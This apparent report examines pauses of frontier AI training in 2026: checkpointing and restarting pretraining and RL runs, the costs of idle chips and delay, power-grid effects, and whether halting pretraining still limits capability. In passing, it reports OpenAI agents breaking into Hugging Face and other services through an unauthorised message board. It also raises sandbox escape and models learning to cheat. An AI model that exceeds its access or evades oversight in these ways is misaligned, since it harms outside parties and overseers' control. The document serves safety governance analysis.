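Anthropic's delay is harder to check because the run had not begun. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining other models and would have turned to post-training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

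Some better evidence suggests that the delay was real. On 26 October, before selling shares to the public, Anthropic told investors in a formal filing that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model by more than a month. A false statement in such a filing carries legal risk, and even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic had probably moved something. The filing does not show what the company did with the computing power during the delay.

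Amodei wants the law to require independent evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to an employee's, and says Anthropic has begun working with some. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, says their role is to assess the company's safety practices. These evaluators could see whether a run had stopped and what had replaced it, if the company let them see its computing records and publish their findings.

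## How is a training run stopped and restarted?

A training run repeats a short cycle, called a step, many thousands of times, and a developer can stop it between any two steps. In each step, the processors run the model on a batch of data and measure its errors. They then calculate the gradient, which gives the direction to move each weight to reduce those errors, and adjust all the weights slightly. The developer stops the run by ending the programs that carry out these steps. To continue later, the developer needs a checkpoint that records everything the next step depends on.

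### What a checkpoint holds

The weights alone are enough to run a model but not to resume training it properly. Developers train most large models with Adam, an optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights). For every weight, Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares, and it uses both to steady the changes. These averages, which carry over from one step to the next, are the optimizer state. If a developer leaves them out of the checkpoint, training can resume with large spikes in error or erratic updates, according to *LLMTailor* (2026).

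The other contents are tiny but matter. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) lists step counters, the position reached in the training data, the state of the random-number generators, the configuration and a list of the data files. Without the position in the data, the run would repeat or skip some text. *FastPersist* (2024) also includes the learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of the adjustments at each point in the run.

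Nearly all of a checkpoint's size comes from the weights and the optimizer state. In mixed-precision training, which is common, the model calculates with 16-bit copies of its weights, which take 2 bytes each. For each weight, the optimizer also keeps a more precise 32-bit copy and the two running averages, and each of these three values takes 4 bytes. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) puts the total at 14 bytes per parameter (a parameter is, in effect, a weight). A model with a trillion parameters therefore needs a checkpoint of about 14 terabytes, of which only 2 are the 16-bit weights needed to run the model.

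Some software saves less data. Tao and colleagues' system leaves out the 16-bit weights and recreates them from the 32-bit copy on loading, which reduces the total to 12 bytes per parameter. Their checkpoint for a model with 167 billion parameters took up about 2 terabytes.

### How thousands of processors save it

A large model doesn't fit on one GPU, the type of chip most developers use for training, so the developer divides the weights and optimizer state among many. Each GPU saves its own share. If 16,384 GPUs divided a 14-terabyte checkpoint evenly, each would save less than a gigabyte.

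In the system of Tao and colleagues, the software first copies each GPU's share to the ordinary memory of the computer that houses it. It then labels every piece with its place in the full model and writes it to a file. If several GPUs hold the same piece, only one of them writes it. All the pieces must come from the same step, because a mixture of older and newer pieces would not match any state the run had been in.

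Where to store the copies depends on what might fail. Han and colleagues keep some in the memory of the same machine, where they survive a software crash, and some in a neighbouring machine, in case the first one breaks. They also send full copies to remote storage, less often, in case a whole rack of machines loses power.

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that saves a training run's progress to memory after every step and sends backup copies to other machines while the network is idle. In tests on 2,048 to 16,384 GPUs, each save delayed training by 0.04 seconds or less, compared with 7 to 13 seconds for a standard method.

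These copies in memory are designed for failures that affect part of a cluster. A developer that halts a whole run and gives the machines to another project loses the copies, so it has to save a complete checkpoint to permanent storage first or restart later from an older one.

### How often to save

Saving more often slows training but reduces the work lost in a failure. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) shows how to balance the two. Suppose a failure happens every M minutes on average, each save holds up training for S minutes, and the developer saves every T minutes.

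Between two failures there are M/T saves, which cost S × M/T minutes in total. The failure then destroys half an interval of work on average, or T/2 minutes. Recovery takes time too, but that time doesn't depend on T. The total loss is smallest when

T = √(2 × S × M)

This is the Young–Daly rule, which J. W. Young published in 1974. J. T. Daly later refined it to account for the time a system needs to recover, though the refinement makes little difference when failures are rare.

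*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of pretraining Meta's 405-billion-parameter model on about 16,000 GPUs, which is one every 3.1 hours, or 186 minutes. (The figure of 2.78 hours that Wan and colleagues quote also counts 47 planned interruptions.) If each save held up training for one minute, the best interval between saves would be √(2 × 1 × 186), or about 19 minutes. An unplanned stop would then destroy at most about 19 minutes of work, and half that on average. Saving would take about 5% of the run's time, and repeating lost work another 5%.

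The one-minute save is an assumption, and the calculation should count only the time training has to wait for the save. If that wait is one second, the interval between saves falls to two and a half minutes.

A deliberate halt can lose less than that. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes a run whose developers added a way to save the current results before ending the job, which reduces the loss to roughly the time it takes to write one checkpoint. The 19 minutes apply to an emergency stop without a save.

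The rule also assumes that someone notices a failure quickly. Saxena and colleagues recommend keeping more than one checkpoint, since an error found late may already have corrupted the latest one. Older checkpoints are also useful when the problem is in a model's behaviour, which can take much longer to notice than a broken chip. Anthropic could roll Mythos Preview back by three days only because it had kept an older checkpoint.

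### Restarting is routine

To restart a run, the control software starts the training programs on each machine and reconnects them. Each GPU loads its share of the checkpoint, and the software moves to the saved position in the data. The run then repeats any steps it had completed since the last save.

How long a restart takes depends mainly on how much the developer has to set up again. When Wan and colleagues restarted a job on 16,384 GPUs to change its code, requesting all the machines again took 768 seconds, while reusing the existing set-up took 65. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) reports a recovery time of 88 seconds on 64 GPUs, even with checkpoints in memory and spare machines ready. Repeating lost work took 53 of those seconds.

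Developers also routinely stop runs on purpose. Over three months, Wan and colleagues recorded 9,582 manual restarts to change code or data, about 17% of all incidents on ByteDance's training platform. Even so, one three-month job on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97% of its time on productive training.

At the largest scale, interruptions are so frequent that developers try to avoid stopping the whole run. *Gemini 2.5* (Google's Gemini team, 2025) reports hardware failures several times an hour. When some chips fail, the system carries on with the rest at about 97% of normal speed. Each interruption lasts tens of seconds, whereas waiting for replacement machines would take ten minutes or more. Larger clusters will need such methods even more. Kim and colleagues cite a projection of one failure about every 14 minutes on 131,072 GPUs. If each recovery took 88 seconds, recovery would take up more than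 a tenth of the run.

Halting a pretraining run uses tools that developers already rely on every day, but those tools are built to keep runs going. Meta needed significant manual intervention only three times in those 54 days, because software handled the other interruptions. Switching off a few racks would probably not halt a run like this, because the control software would treat it as another hardware failure and look for replacements. Whoever orders the halt has to make sure that the job itself ends and doesn't restart automatically.

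Stopping everything at once also strains the electricity grid. Meta found that starting or shutting down an entire job could change a data centre's power use by tens of megawatts within moments. A developer with time to plan could presumably shut the job down in stages.

### Why reinforcement learning is harder to stop cleanly

Pretraining data is stored in files and is still available when the run restarts. In RL, however, the model produces its own data by attempting tasks, and a halt can interrupt thousands of attempts partway through.

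*Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes how a reinforcement learning (RL) run works. Some GPUs run the model to generate attempts, while others adjust the weights. In simpler setups, the same GPUs switch between the two jobs. When the GPUs are separate, both jobs can run at once, and the generating GPUs regularly fetch new weights from the learning GPUs. Computers without GPUs connect the model to its tools and keep track of unfinished attempts. A checkpoint of the weights and optimizer state saves only the learning part.

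If the developer restarts everything, the attempts in progress are usually lost. An attempt at fixing software may involve many rounds of writing code, running it and reading the results. According to Chen and colleagues, generating attempts takes about 80% of post-training time for reasoning tasks and 50% for tasks with tools. An RL step can last minutes or hours, whereas a pretraining step takes seconds, so losing an unfinished RL step wastes far more time.

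The generating machines and the learning machines can also end up with different versions of the weights. Suppose the learning machines last saved at step 100 and the run stops at step 105. The learning machines can return only to step 100, but the generating machines may hold weights from step 105. The generating machines' attempts would then come from a version of the model that the learning machines no longer have. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend saving after every step. This should be practical, because each save pauses the learning machines for less than five seconds and the other machines can keep working.

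Their own system restarts only the part that failed. In a test on 256 GPUs with faults in a tenth of the steps, it kept the run productive over 80% of the time, compared with 60% when every fault restarted the whole run. But the method is of little help in a deliberate halt, because it depends on the healthy machines continuing to generate attempts.

The environment the model practises in has its own state. *DeltaBox* (2026) divides a sandbox's state into its files and the memory of its running programs. Many agent systems can undo changes to files but leave the programs as they were, so the two no longer match. For example, a program might still hold a file in memory that no longer exists on disk.

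Newer research systems save a sandbox's files and running programs. *Planarian* (2026) takes a snapshot of both, which it can use to restore or copy the sandbox. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) describes a similar method that also saves a web browser's memory. But restoring a snapshot closes network connections, so the model has to open new ones. The researchers check that the restored environment looks the same and gives the same test results, but they warn that this doesn't prove the two states are identical. Any outside service the task involves will also have kept running in the meantime.

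The developer can stop an RL run more cleanly by giving the model no new tasks, letting it finish the attempts already under way, completing the step and then saving. This may mean waiting hours for the longest attempts. It works for a planned pause for maintenance but not for a halt because a model has escaped its sandbox, since the developer then wants to avoid letting it finish. Safety halts are therefore the most likely to leave an RL run with a step half done.

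Throwing away only the unfinished attempts can also distort the training. Long attempts are more likely to be unfinished at the halt, so training only on the completed ones would favour short tasks. The developer can avoid this by repeating the whole step.

### Resuming under different conditions

A restarted run can, in principle, continue exactly as if it had never stopped. According to Kim and colleagues, this requires the same data in the same order, the same random numbers, the same starting state and configuration, and deterministic execution, meaning that identical inputs always give identical results.

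Different hardware can break the last condition because computers round numbers, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 both times and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds up to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but changing the type or number of chips can still change the order of additions, and so the last digits of the result. Kim and colleagues warn that these small differences can lead to a different final model, and that engineers may find it hard to trace the cause.

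Changing how a model is divided among machines is easier than it used to be. Tao and colleagues' software records where each piece belongs in the full model so that a checkpoint can be loaded onto a different arrangement of GPUs, although they haven't measured such a restart. The machines also have to divide up the data again, and *ByteCheckpoint* (2024) describes how to do this for each machine's position in the data and for text the machine has loaded but not yet used. Changing the model's width or layers, however, makes it a different model, and the old checkpoint will no longer fit directly.

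Changing the code for a run doesn't necessarily change the results. After altering their code, ByteDance's engineers sometimes go back several steps and repeat them to check that the model's measured errors match the earlier ones bit for bit. Other changes, such as skipping a faulty batch of data, are meant to alter the run. In one month-long job at ByteDance, 31 restarts were for changes to code or data. Meta also changed its mix of data while pretraining Llama 3. Since developers choose to make such changes, they probably care less about continuing a run exactly than about getting a good final model.

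A new environment matters more in RL because it changes what the model learns from. When OpenAI resumed training in October with stored web pages instead of the live internet, it could restore the exact weights but not the environment they had been trained in. A model that had learned to rely on live searches might have to learn a different approach. The developer has to test the model again to see how its behaviour changes, and can't treat the difference as a small numerical error.

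### How much of a halted run comes back?

| Part of the run | How it returns | What this depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, optimizer state, position in the data and random numbers | Exactly | An intact checkpoint that contains all of them |
| Pretraining steps since the last checkpoint | Exactly or approximately | Whether the developer can repeat them under identical conditions |
| The future course of pretraining | Exactly or approximately | Whether hardware, software and data stay the same |
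| Finished RL attempts | Exactly | Whether the developer saved them, along with the matching weights |
| Unfinished RL attempts | Approximately or not at all | Whether the developer saved both the attempt and its sandbox |
| Live connections to outside services | Not at all | The model can only open new ones |
| Actions that affected outside systems | Not undone by restoring the model | Other people may be able to repair some of the damage |

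A developer can therefore undo a halt to pretraining almost completely. After a halt to RL, the developer can restore the model but only part of the work in progress. If the developer saves after each step, usually no more than the current step is lost, so this loss is a poor reason to delay a halt when a model is misbehaving. In both cases, the developer can't recover the time lost or the cost of keeping the machines waiting.

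An exact restart also restores any faults the model had when the checkpoint was saved, such as a learned tendency to cheat. The developer then has to either return to an earlier checkpoint, losing the useful training since then, or try to train the behaviour away.

Most of the evidence on restarting comes from interruptions lasting seconds or hours. After a halt of months, a checkpoint alone isn't enough to resume a run, because it lists its data files but doesn't contain them, and it can't run without compatible software. To be able to resume, a developer also has to keep the data, the code and, for RL, the environments. It also needs enough suitable chips to be free when it restarts.

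## What does a pause cost?

A developer that pauses a training run can usually recover its model, but the delay still has costs. Machines may sit idle, and staff have to do whatever work the developer requires before resuming. The next product comes out later, and rivals may gain ground. The cost of idle machines is the easiest to calculate but probably not the largest.

### Idle machines

The cost of idle machines is:

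processors × hourly cost × hours × share that cannot be put to other work

Suppose a developer pauses a run on 100,000 processors that cost $2 to $3 an hour each. If the developer can't use any of them for other work, the pause costs $4.8 million to $7.2 million a day, or about $67 million to $101 million for two weeks.

Those prices fit the H100, an older NVIDIA chip that is still in heavy demand. The research firm SemiAnalysis lists its rental price as $2.82 an hour in its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian report on figures from the company Silicon Data, puts the H100 close to $3 in August and NVIDIA's newer B200 at about $5.50 to $5.80. Estimates for the B200 vary widely. SemiAnalysis lists it at $3.68, while the cloud company Nebius set a price of $8.50 from October for customers without a long contract, according to Asianet Newsable's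 *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

The table shows what a two-week pause on 100,000 processors would cost at different prices and levels of reuse.

| Hourly cost per processor | Nothing reused | Half reused | 85% reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $67 million | $34 million | $10 million |
| $3 | $101 million | $50 million | $15 million |
| $5.50 | $185 million | $92 million | $28 million |

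The last column uses the rate of reuse from OpenAI's August restrictions on Astra.

In 2026, a developer that paused a training run could easily find other work for its machines. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported early in the year that short-term rental capacity had sold out for every type of chip, and that customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for some B200s. A developer with popular products can move chips from a paused run to serving customers, or use them to test the paused model's safety. The formula counts a reused machine as costing nothing. This slightly understates the cost, because the developer presumably expected more value from the training than from the work that replaced it.

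The developer bears nearly all of this cost, since it usually has to pay its suppliers whether or not it uses the machines. In a draft prospectus, Anthropic told investors that it expected to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over a decade. According to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, Anthropic either cannot cancel about 80% of that spending or must pay regardless of use. A pause therefore wastes part of what the developer already has to pay for machines, without adding to that bill.

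For a large developer, the waste in this example would be noticeable but bearable. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, or nearly $700 million every two weeks. Idling 100,000 processors for two weeks, at $2 to $3 an hour each, would waste an amount equal to 10% to 15% of that.

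### Meeting the condition for resuming

In August OpenAI wrote that securing its research environments had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no total, but estimated that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model inference it monitors.

Monitoring raises the cost of a whole training run by a smaller percentage, because only part of the run is inference. If inference takes half the computing, in line with Chen and colleagues' timings for tasks with tools, monitoring adds about 10% to the cost of the run. For 100,000 processors at $2 to $3 an hour, monitoring would cost $480,000 to $720,000 a day. After three weeks of training, the developer would have spent as much on monitoring as a two-week pause with 85% reuse would cost, and it would have to keep paying until the run ended.

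An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would not pass this cost on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Outsiders can't calculate the total cost because OpenAI hasn't said how much of its computing it monitors.

A developer may also have to find out what happened before it can fix a problem. By 5 August OpenAI had used 3 million GPU-hours to investigate the July break-in at Hugging Face, with AI models searching more than 7 billion log entries. Forlini (2026), in the Fortune article *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, reports experts' estimates that this computing was worth $4 million to $15 million, depending on the chips, and calls about $7 million a safe bet.

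That much computing would occupy the 100,000 processors in the example for only 30 hours. But the figure leaves out staff time, and the investigation was still going on. Forlini also cautions that OpenAI may have taken the computing from its existing research budget. In that case, using it slowed the company's research instead of increasing its spending.

We shouldn't count all of this as a cost of the pause. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI told reporters its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident. If a developer needs better isolation and monitoring to train its next model safely, it should pay for them whether or not it pauses. A developer that skips this work may leave others to deal with the damage. OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face and four other services, whose owners had no say in how OpenAI secured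 its tests.

### Late products and gaining rivals

Delay matters to developers because new models bring in much of their revenue. In one recent quarter, Anthropic earned more than 80% of its revenue from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that the company also told investors it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive.

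Even a small loss of sales could exceed the cost of idle machines. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $17 billion, or about $2.6 billion every two weeks. If a late model reduced sales by 5% for two weeks, Anthropic would lose about $130 million in revenue. The 5% is an assumption, and the real figure could be much lower because existing models keep selling and some customers will buy later.

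The loss may also come long after the pause. When OpenAI paused RL in August, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones. Customers lose out too, because they have to wait for a better model. If the developer also withdraws the model internally, its staff can no longer use it in their work.

The faster the field moves, the further a developer falls behind during a pause. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into a Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it estimates that the best score rises by about 15 points a year. At that rate, it would rise by about 0.6 points in two weeks and about 7.5 points in six months.

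Yeni Şafak also cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models are about four months behind closed ones, which would be about 5 points. A leading developer that stopped improving its models for two weeks would keep most of that lead. If it stopped for six months while open models improved at their usual rate, it would end up about two months behind them.

The pauses in 2026 probably set the developers back less than this, because they continued other research. But progress isn't steady. If the paused model was about to speed up the developer's own research, even a short pause could delay several later models.

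Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the resulting problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by carrying on whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped. A few days before OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic said its own safeguards were good enough that it did not need to slow down.

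Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less cautious competitors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concludes from the company's prospectus that it won't slow frontier AI development on its own. Yet Anthropic chose to delay its next pretraining run by about six weeks without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Developers may be willing to pause alone for a few weeks but not for several months.

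If the leading developers all paused for the same length of time, they would lose ground only to developers outside the agreement. Slower progress would still be a loss for the paused companies and for people who would have benefited from their models sooner. People who think AI is advancing too fast would want that slowdown, unless it let a less careful developer take the lead.

### Why a long pause is different

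A six-month pause would not cost 13 times as much as a two-week pause. During a short pause, researchers can strengthen sandboxes, test snapshots and prepare the next run. Over several months, people who specialise in training large models may run out of this work, and rivals may hire them. No pause in 2026 lasted long enough to show how many would leave.

A longer pause gives a developer time to get out of some contracts, but not most. Anthropic's draft prospectus said it could cancel most of the computing it rents from Elon Musk's xAI, also known as SpaceXAI, with 90 days' notice. Under later agreements, it expects to pay the company about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. If the same notice period still applies, Anthropic would save nothing on this computing in a two-week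 pause, but could save about $9 billion in a six-month one. It might not be able to rent the machines again afterwards.

AI developers usually rent large clusters on four- or five-year contracts, according to SemiAnalysis. During a long pause, they could try to sublet the machines, as some smaller renters already do. But Google's specialised chips are riskier to lease to someone else than NVIDIA's because they suit fewer users, says Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA (UA.News, *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*).

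Chips also lose value as they age. If a chip has a useful life of six years, a two-week pause takes up about 0.6% of it and a six-month pause about 8%. The rental price already includes this loss, so adding it to the formula would count it twice. In 2026 chips held their value unusually well. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found rents 9% to 143% higher than steady depreciation over six years would imply, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. A developer that leaves chips idle during a shortage loses the use of them when they are especially valuable, and after six months its rivals may have newer chips.

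Investors can tolerate a short pause if the company has enough cash. UA.News reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) puts the commitments due over the following year at $70.7 billion, about half that amount.

Some of Anthropic's financing depends on continued growth. It may pay part of its leases by issuing up to $42 billion in convertible notes, loans that the lender can exchange for shares, to the chip company Broadcom. The interest rate is normally 9%, but it rises to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, which would add about $1.7 billion a year on the full amount. A pause that slowed sales for long enough could trigger this increase even if every machine stayed in use.

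If Anthropic could not pay for leased equipment at all, Broadcom would have to cover up to about $43 billion of the loss under a separate deal. A long pause could therefore put suppliers at risk as well as the developer's shareholders, although the developer would probably borrow or resume training before defaulting.

This pressure makes it hard to set the length of a pause on safety grounds alone. Andrew Freedman of the safety group Fathom expects the length of OpenAI's slowdown to depend partly on market pressure. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues that a developer should take as long as it needs to meet a safety standard instead of pausing for a fixed time. A company that doesn't know when it will meet the standard can't tell its staff, suppliers or investors when the costs will end.

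### Switching off a large cluster

A sudden stop can also disrupt the electricity supply outside the company. According to SemiAnalysis, a 100-megawatt cluster holds about 48,000 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips. A cluster of 100,000 would therefore draw about 200 megawatts, and if all the chips stopped at once, most of that demand would disappear within moments. Power stations cannot reduce their output that quickly. NVIDIA explains that this leaves them with excess energy, and other customers may see spikes or dips in voltage.

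In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA describe a related problem in jobs that are still running. The chips in a training job work in step, drawing close to full power while calculating and falling almost to idle power while exchanging results. In a large job, these swings can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts. If their rhythm matches the natural frequency of a generator shaft or a long power line, the vibrations can build up and damage equipment.

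Stopping a training run ends its regular swings in power demand but causes one large drop. Utilities may limit how many megawatts a customer can shed per second and how far its demand can fluctuate. They also compare planned with actual use every 5 to 15 minutes, and may fine customers whose use differs too much from the plan. The developer or the data centre's owner would pay those fines, and any power disturbance would affect neighbouring customers.

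To smooth swings in power use, Choukse and colleagues tested a program called Firefly, which gives chips filler calculations whenever their power use falls. It slowed training by less than 5%, but it shares part of its software with the training job, so a fault in one can bring down the other. That makes it a poor choice for an emergency halt, when the developer may have to kill the training job abruptly. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a similar filler program on a large training cluster.

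NVIDIA's GB200 chips can lower their power gradually when work stops. An operator can set a minimum power level, how long the chip stays there after its work ends, and how fast its power then falls. In a test with the minimum at 65% of rated power, the chips held that level after the work stopped and then ramped down. This wastes energy, and in a simulation of real training with the minimum at 90%, energy use rose by 10.5%. Batteries in the racks waste much less, but Choukse and colleagues think batteries large enough to cover a complete shutdown would cost too much for such a rare event. They recommend using batteries for the regular power swings and the chips' own controls for starting and stopping.

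With these controls, a developer can stop the model immediately and let the power fall gradually. If the utility allows a drop of 1 megawatt per second, a 200-megawatt cluster would take 200 seconds to ramp down and use about 5.6 megawatt-hours in that time. At an assumed $100 per megawatt-hour, that electricity would cost only about $560.

To stop in an orderly way, the developer has to agree beforehand with the utility on limits for the drop in power demand, set up the chips or filler software to meet them, and have a way to warn the grid operator. Even in an emergency that leaves no time to save a checkpoint, the developer can control the drop. Cutting the electricity to the whole site would remove that control, so it makes sense only as a last resort. If the developer moves the machines straight to other work, power demand may barely fall, and the developer avoids most of the cost of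 leaving them idle.

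## Does stopping pretraining still matter when later stages add so much capability?

Stopping pretraining prevents a developer from making new base models, which are the starting point for all later training. The developer can still improve the base models it already has, so a pretraining halt limits what it can build in a year or two more than what it can build next month.

### How a finished base model improves

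A developer can make a base model more capable by training it with RL, running it for longer on each task, giving it tools and other agents to work with, or training it on another model's outputs.

The best-known measurements of how much RL and longer inference improve a model come from OpenAI's 2024 announcement of o1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI charted o1's scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) discusses the philosopher Toby Ord's interpretation of these charts. About 100 times more RL raised the score from around 33% to 66%, while 100 times more inference raised it from around 20% to 80%.

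The RL line rises about half as steeply as the inference line, so Ord concluded that matching the gain from inference would take two successive 100-fold increases in RL, or 10,000 times as much. Epoch AI treats that figure with caution. OpenAI's charts have few data points and no numbers on their horizontal axes, and RL methods have probably improved a lot since. In a study at a much smaller scale, scores rose more than twice as steeply with one RL method as with another.

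RL can also let a model complete tasks that it would previously have failed however much inference it used, largely because the model learns to use long stretches of reasoning and many tool calls effectively. The developer then has to pay for those long outputs every time the model does such a task.

That cost falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini generated about 43 million tokens (short pieces of text) to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT‑5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that costs generally fall five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later. Some of the savings come from training smaller models, but others come from better software for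 running the same weights.

Smaller models improve partly through distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs. A developer's rivals can also distill its models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) cites Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese developer MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude. Distilled models seem to be more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest.

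The gain from tools and teamwork is harder to measure, but the July break-in at Hugging Face gives some idea of it. No OpenAI model had ever correctly answered 198 of the hacking test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. OpenAI gives no figure, but it says that sharing discoveries and computing power, which required no change to the weights, made the agents far more capable than any one of them might have been alone.

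Developers can also run more agents than before. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the capacity to run them grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

### Where the computation goes

Until about September 2024, developers typically used around 100 times as much computation for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). It gives rough costs for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 of $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training. Tripling the pretraining would have cost another $400 million, and tripling the post-training another $4 million. New reinforcement learning methods then made tripling post-training at least as useful as tripling pretraining.

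Epoch AI estimates that these post-training methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training would match a model that cost much more. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI built GPT‑5 by post-training a smaller model as much as it could. Doing the same with a model as large as GPT‑4.5 would have taken more time or experiments than OpenAI could manage while rivals were catching up.

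GPT‑5 was therefore probably the first GPT model trained with less computation than its predecessor, GPT‑4.5. If it had followed the earlier pattern, it would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. But these comparisons cover only the final training run. OpenAI probably used more computation to develop GPT‑5 as a whole than it did for GPT‑4.5, because it was also running more experiments.

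In Epoch AI's example, post-training accounts for about 9% of the cheaper model's cost. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can increase post-training computation tenfold every four months. One such increase would raise post-training's share of the cost to half, and a second would raise it to 91%. In September 2025, Epoch AI thought growth this fast probably couldn't last much more than a year.

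Developers rarely publish how much of their training computation goes to RL. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a vendor's blog post, says Cursor, which makes coding software, disclosed using more computation for RL on its Composer 1.5 model than went into pretraining the base model. The post claims the same is now true at the leading developers, but a single model from a smaller company is weak evidence for that.

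Final runs are a small part of developers' spending on research computing. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs, including pretraining and post-training, took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending in 2024. For the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, whose figures mostly come from 2025, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and models that the companies never released. These estimates are uncertain, and they measure spending rather than computation. The final runs' share of computation was probably higher, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

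A company that halts a final run can therefore continue most of its research, including the experiments it uses to improve the next run. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that research will take up a still larger share of computing, with a leading company eventually using 35% of its total for experiments and another 20% to generate training data.

### The case that a pretraining halt misses its target

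Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argued that the consequences of this shift depend on whether developers use the extra inference to serve customers or as part of a more complex internal training programme.

If most of the extra computing used to run models serves customers, Ord expected it to derail AI regulation based on training-compute thresholds. Such rules miss any ability that appears only when someone runs the finished model for longer. Gradient Flow's *AI Governance at the Crossroads* also argues that a model trained below a threshold could later gain advanced abilities through heavy inference. Ord thought securing a model's weights would become less important too, presumably because a thief would need many chips to get the most out of them. A later version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), is more cautious and says that securing weights would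 become only "somewhat" less important.

Ord was writing about thresholds, but the argument also applies to halts, and extra inference inside the company makes it stronger. RL consists largely of inference, so a developer that stops pretraining can use the same chips for RL.

Kourabi and Patel (2026), analysts at SemiAnalysis, claim that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT‑5 series on the same base model, GPT‑4o. If they are right, banning new pretraining as soon as OpenAI finished that base model would not have prevented any of the later ones.

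Falling prices make a pretraining halt even less effective. Ord sees the cost of inference as a lasting burden, which would limit how widely people could use the most demanding abilities. But if the cost of a given ability falls as fast as Epoch AI reports, an ability that is too expensive for most users when a halt begins could become affordable before the halt ends.

### What a new base model adds

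Pretraining seems to have still been working when developers moved away from larger runs. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow used Meta's eight text-only Llama 3 models to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pretraining computation. GPT‑4.5, which used about ten times as much pretraining computation as GPT‑4, did at least as well as this trend predicted. Other stages of training offered better performance for far less money. This is a rough calculation on a personal blog, but it fits Epoch AI's account of GPT‑5.

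Those gains require much more additional computation as post-training grows. Once post-training accounts for most of the computation used to train a model, tripling it nearly triples the total, and a larger base model starts to look worthwhile again. For this reason, Epoch AI predicted that GPT‑6 would probably use more training computation than GPT‑4.5.

When GPT‑6 Astra came out, OpenAI credited advances in pretraining as well as RL and alignment, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*. This is consistent with the prediction but doesn't confirm it, because the pretraining advances could have come from better data or methods instead of more computation.

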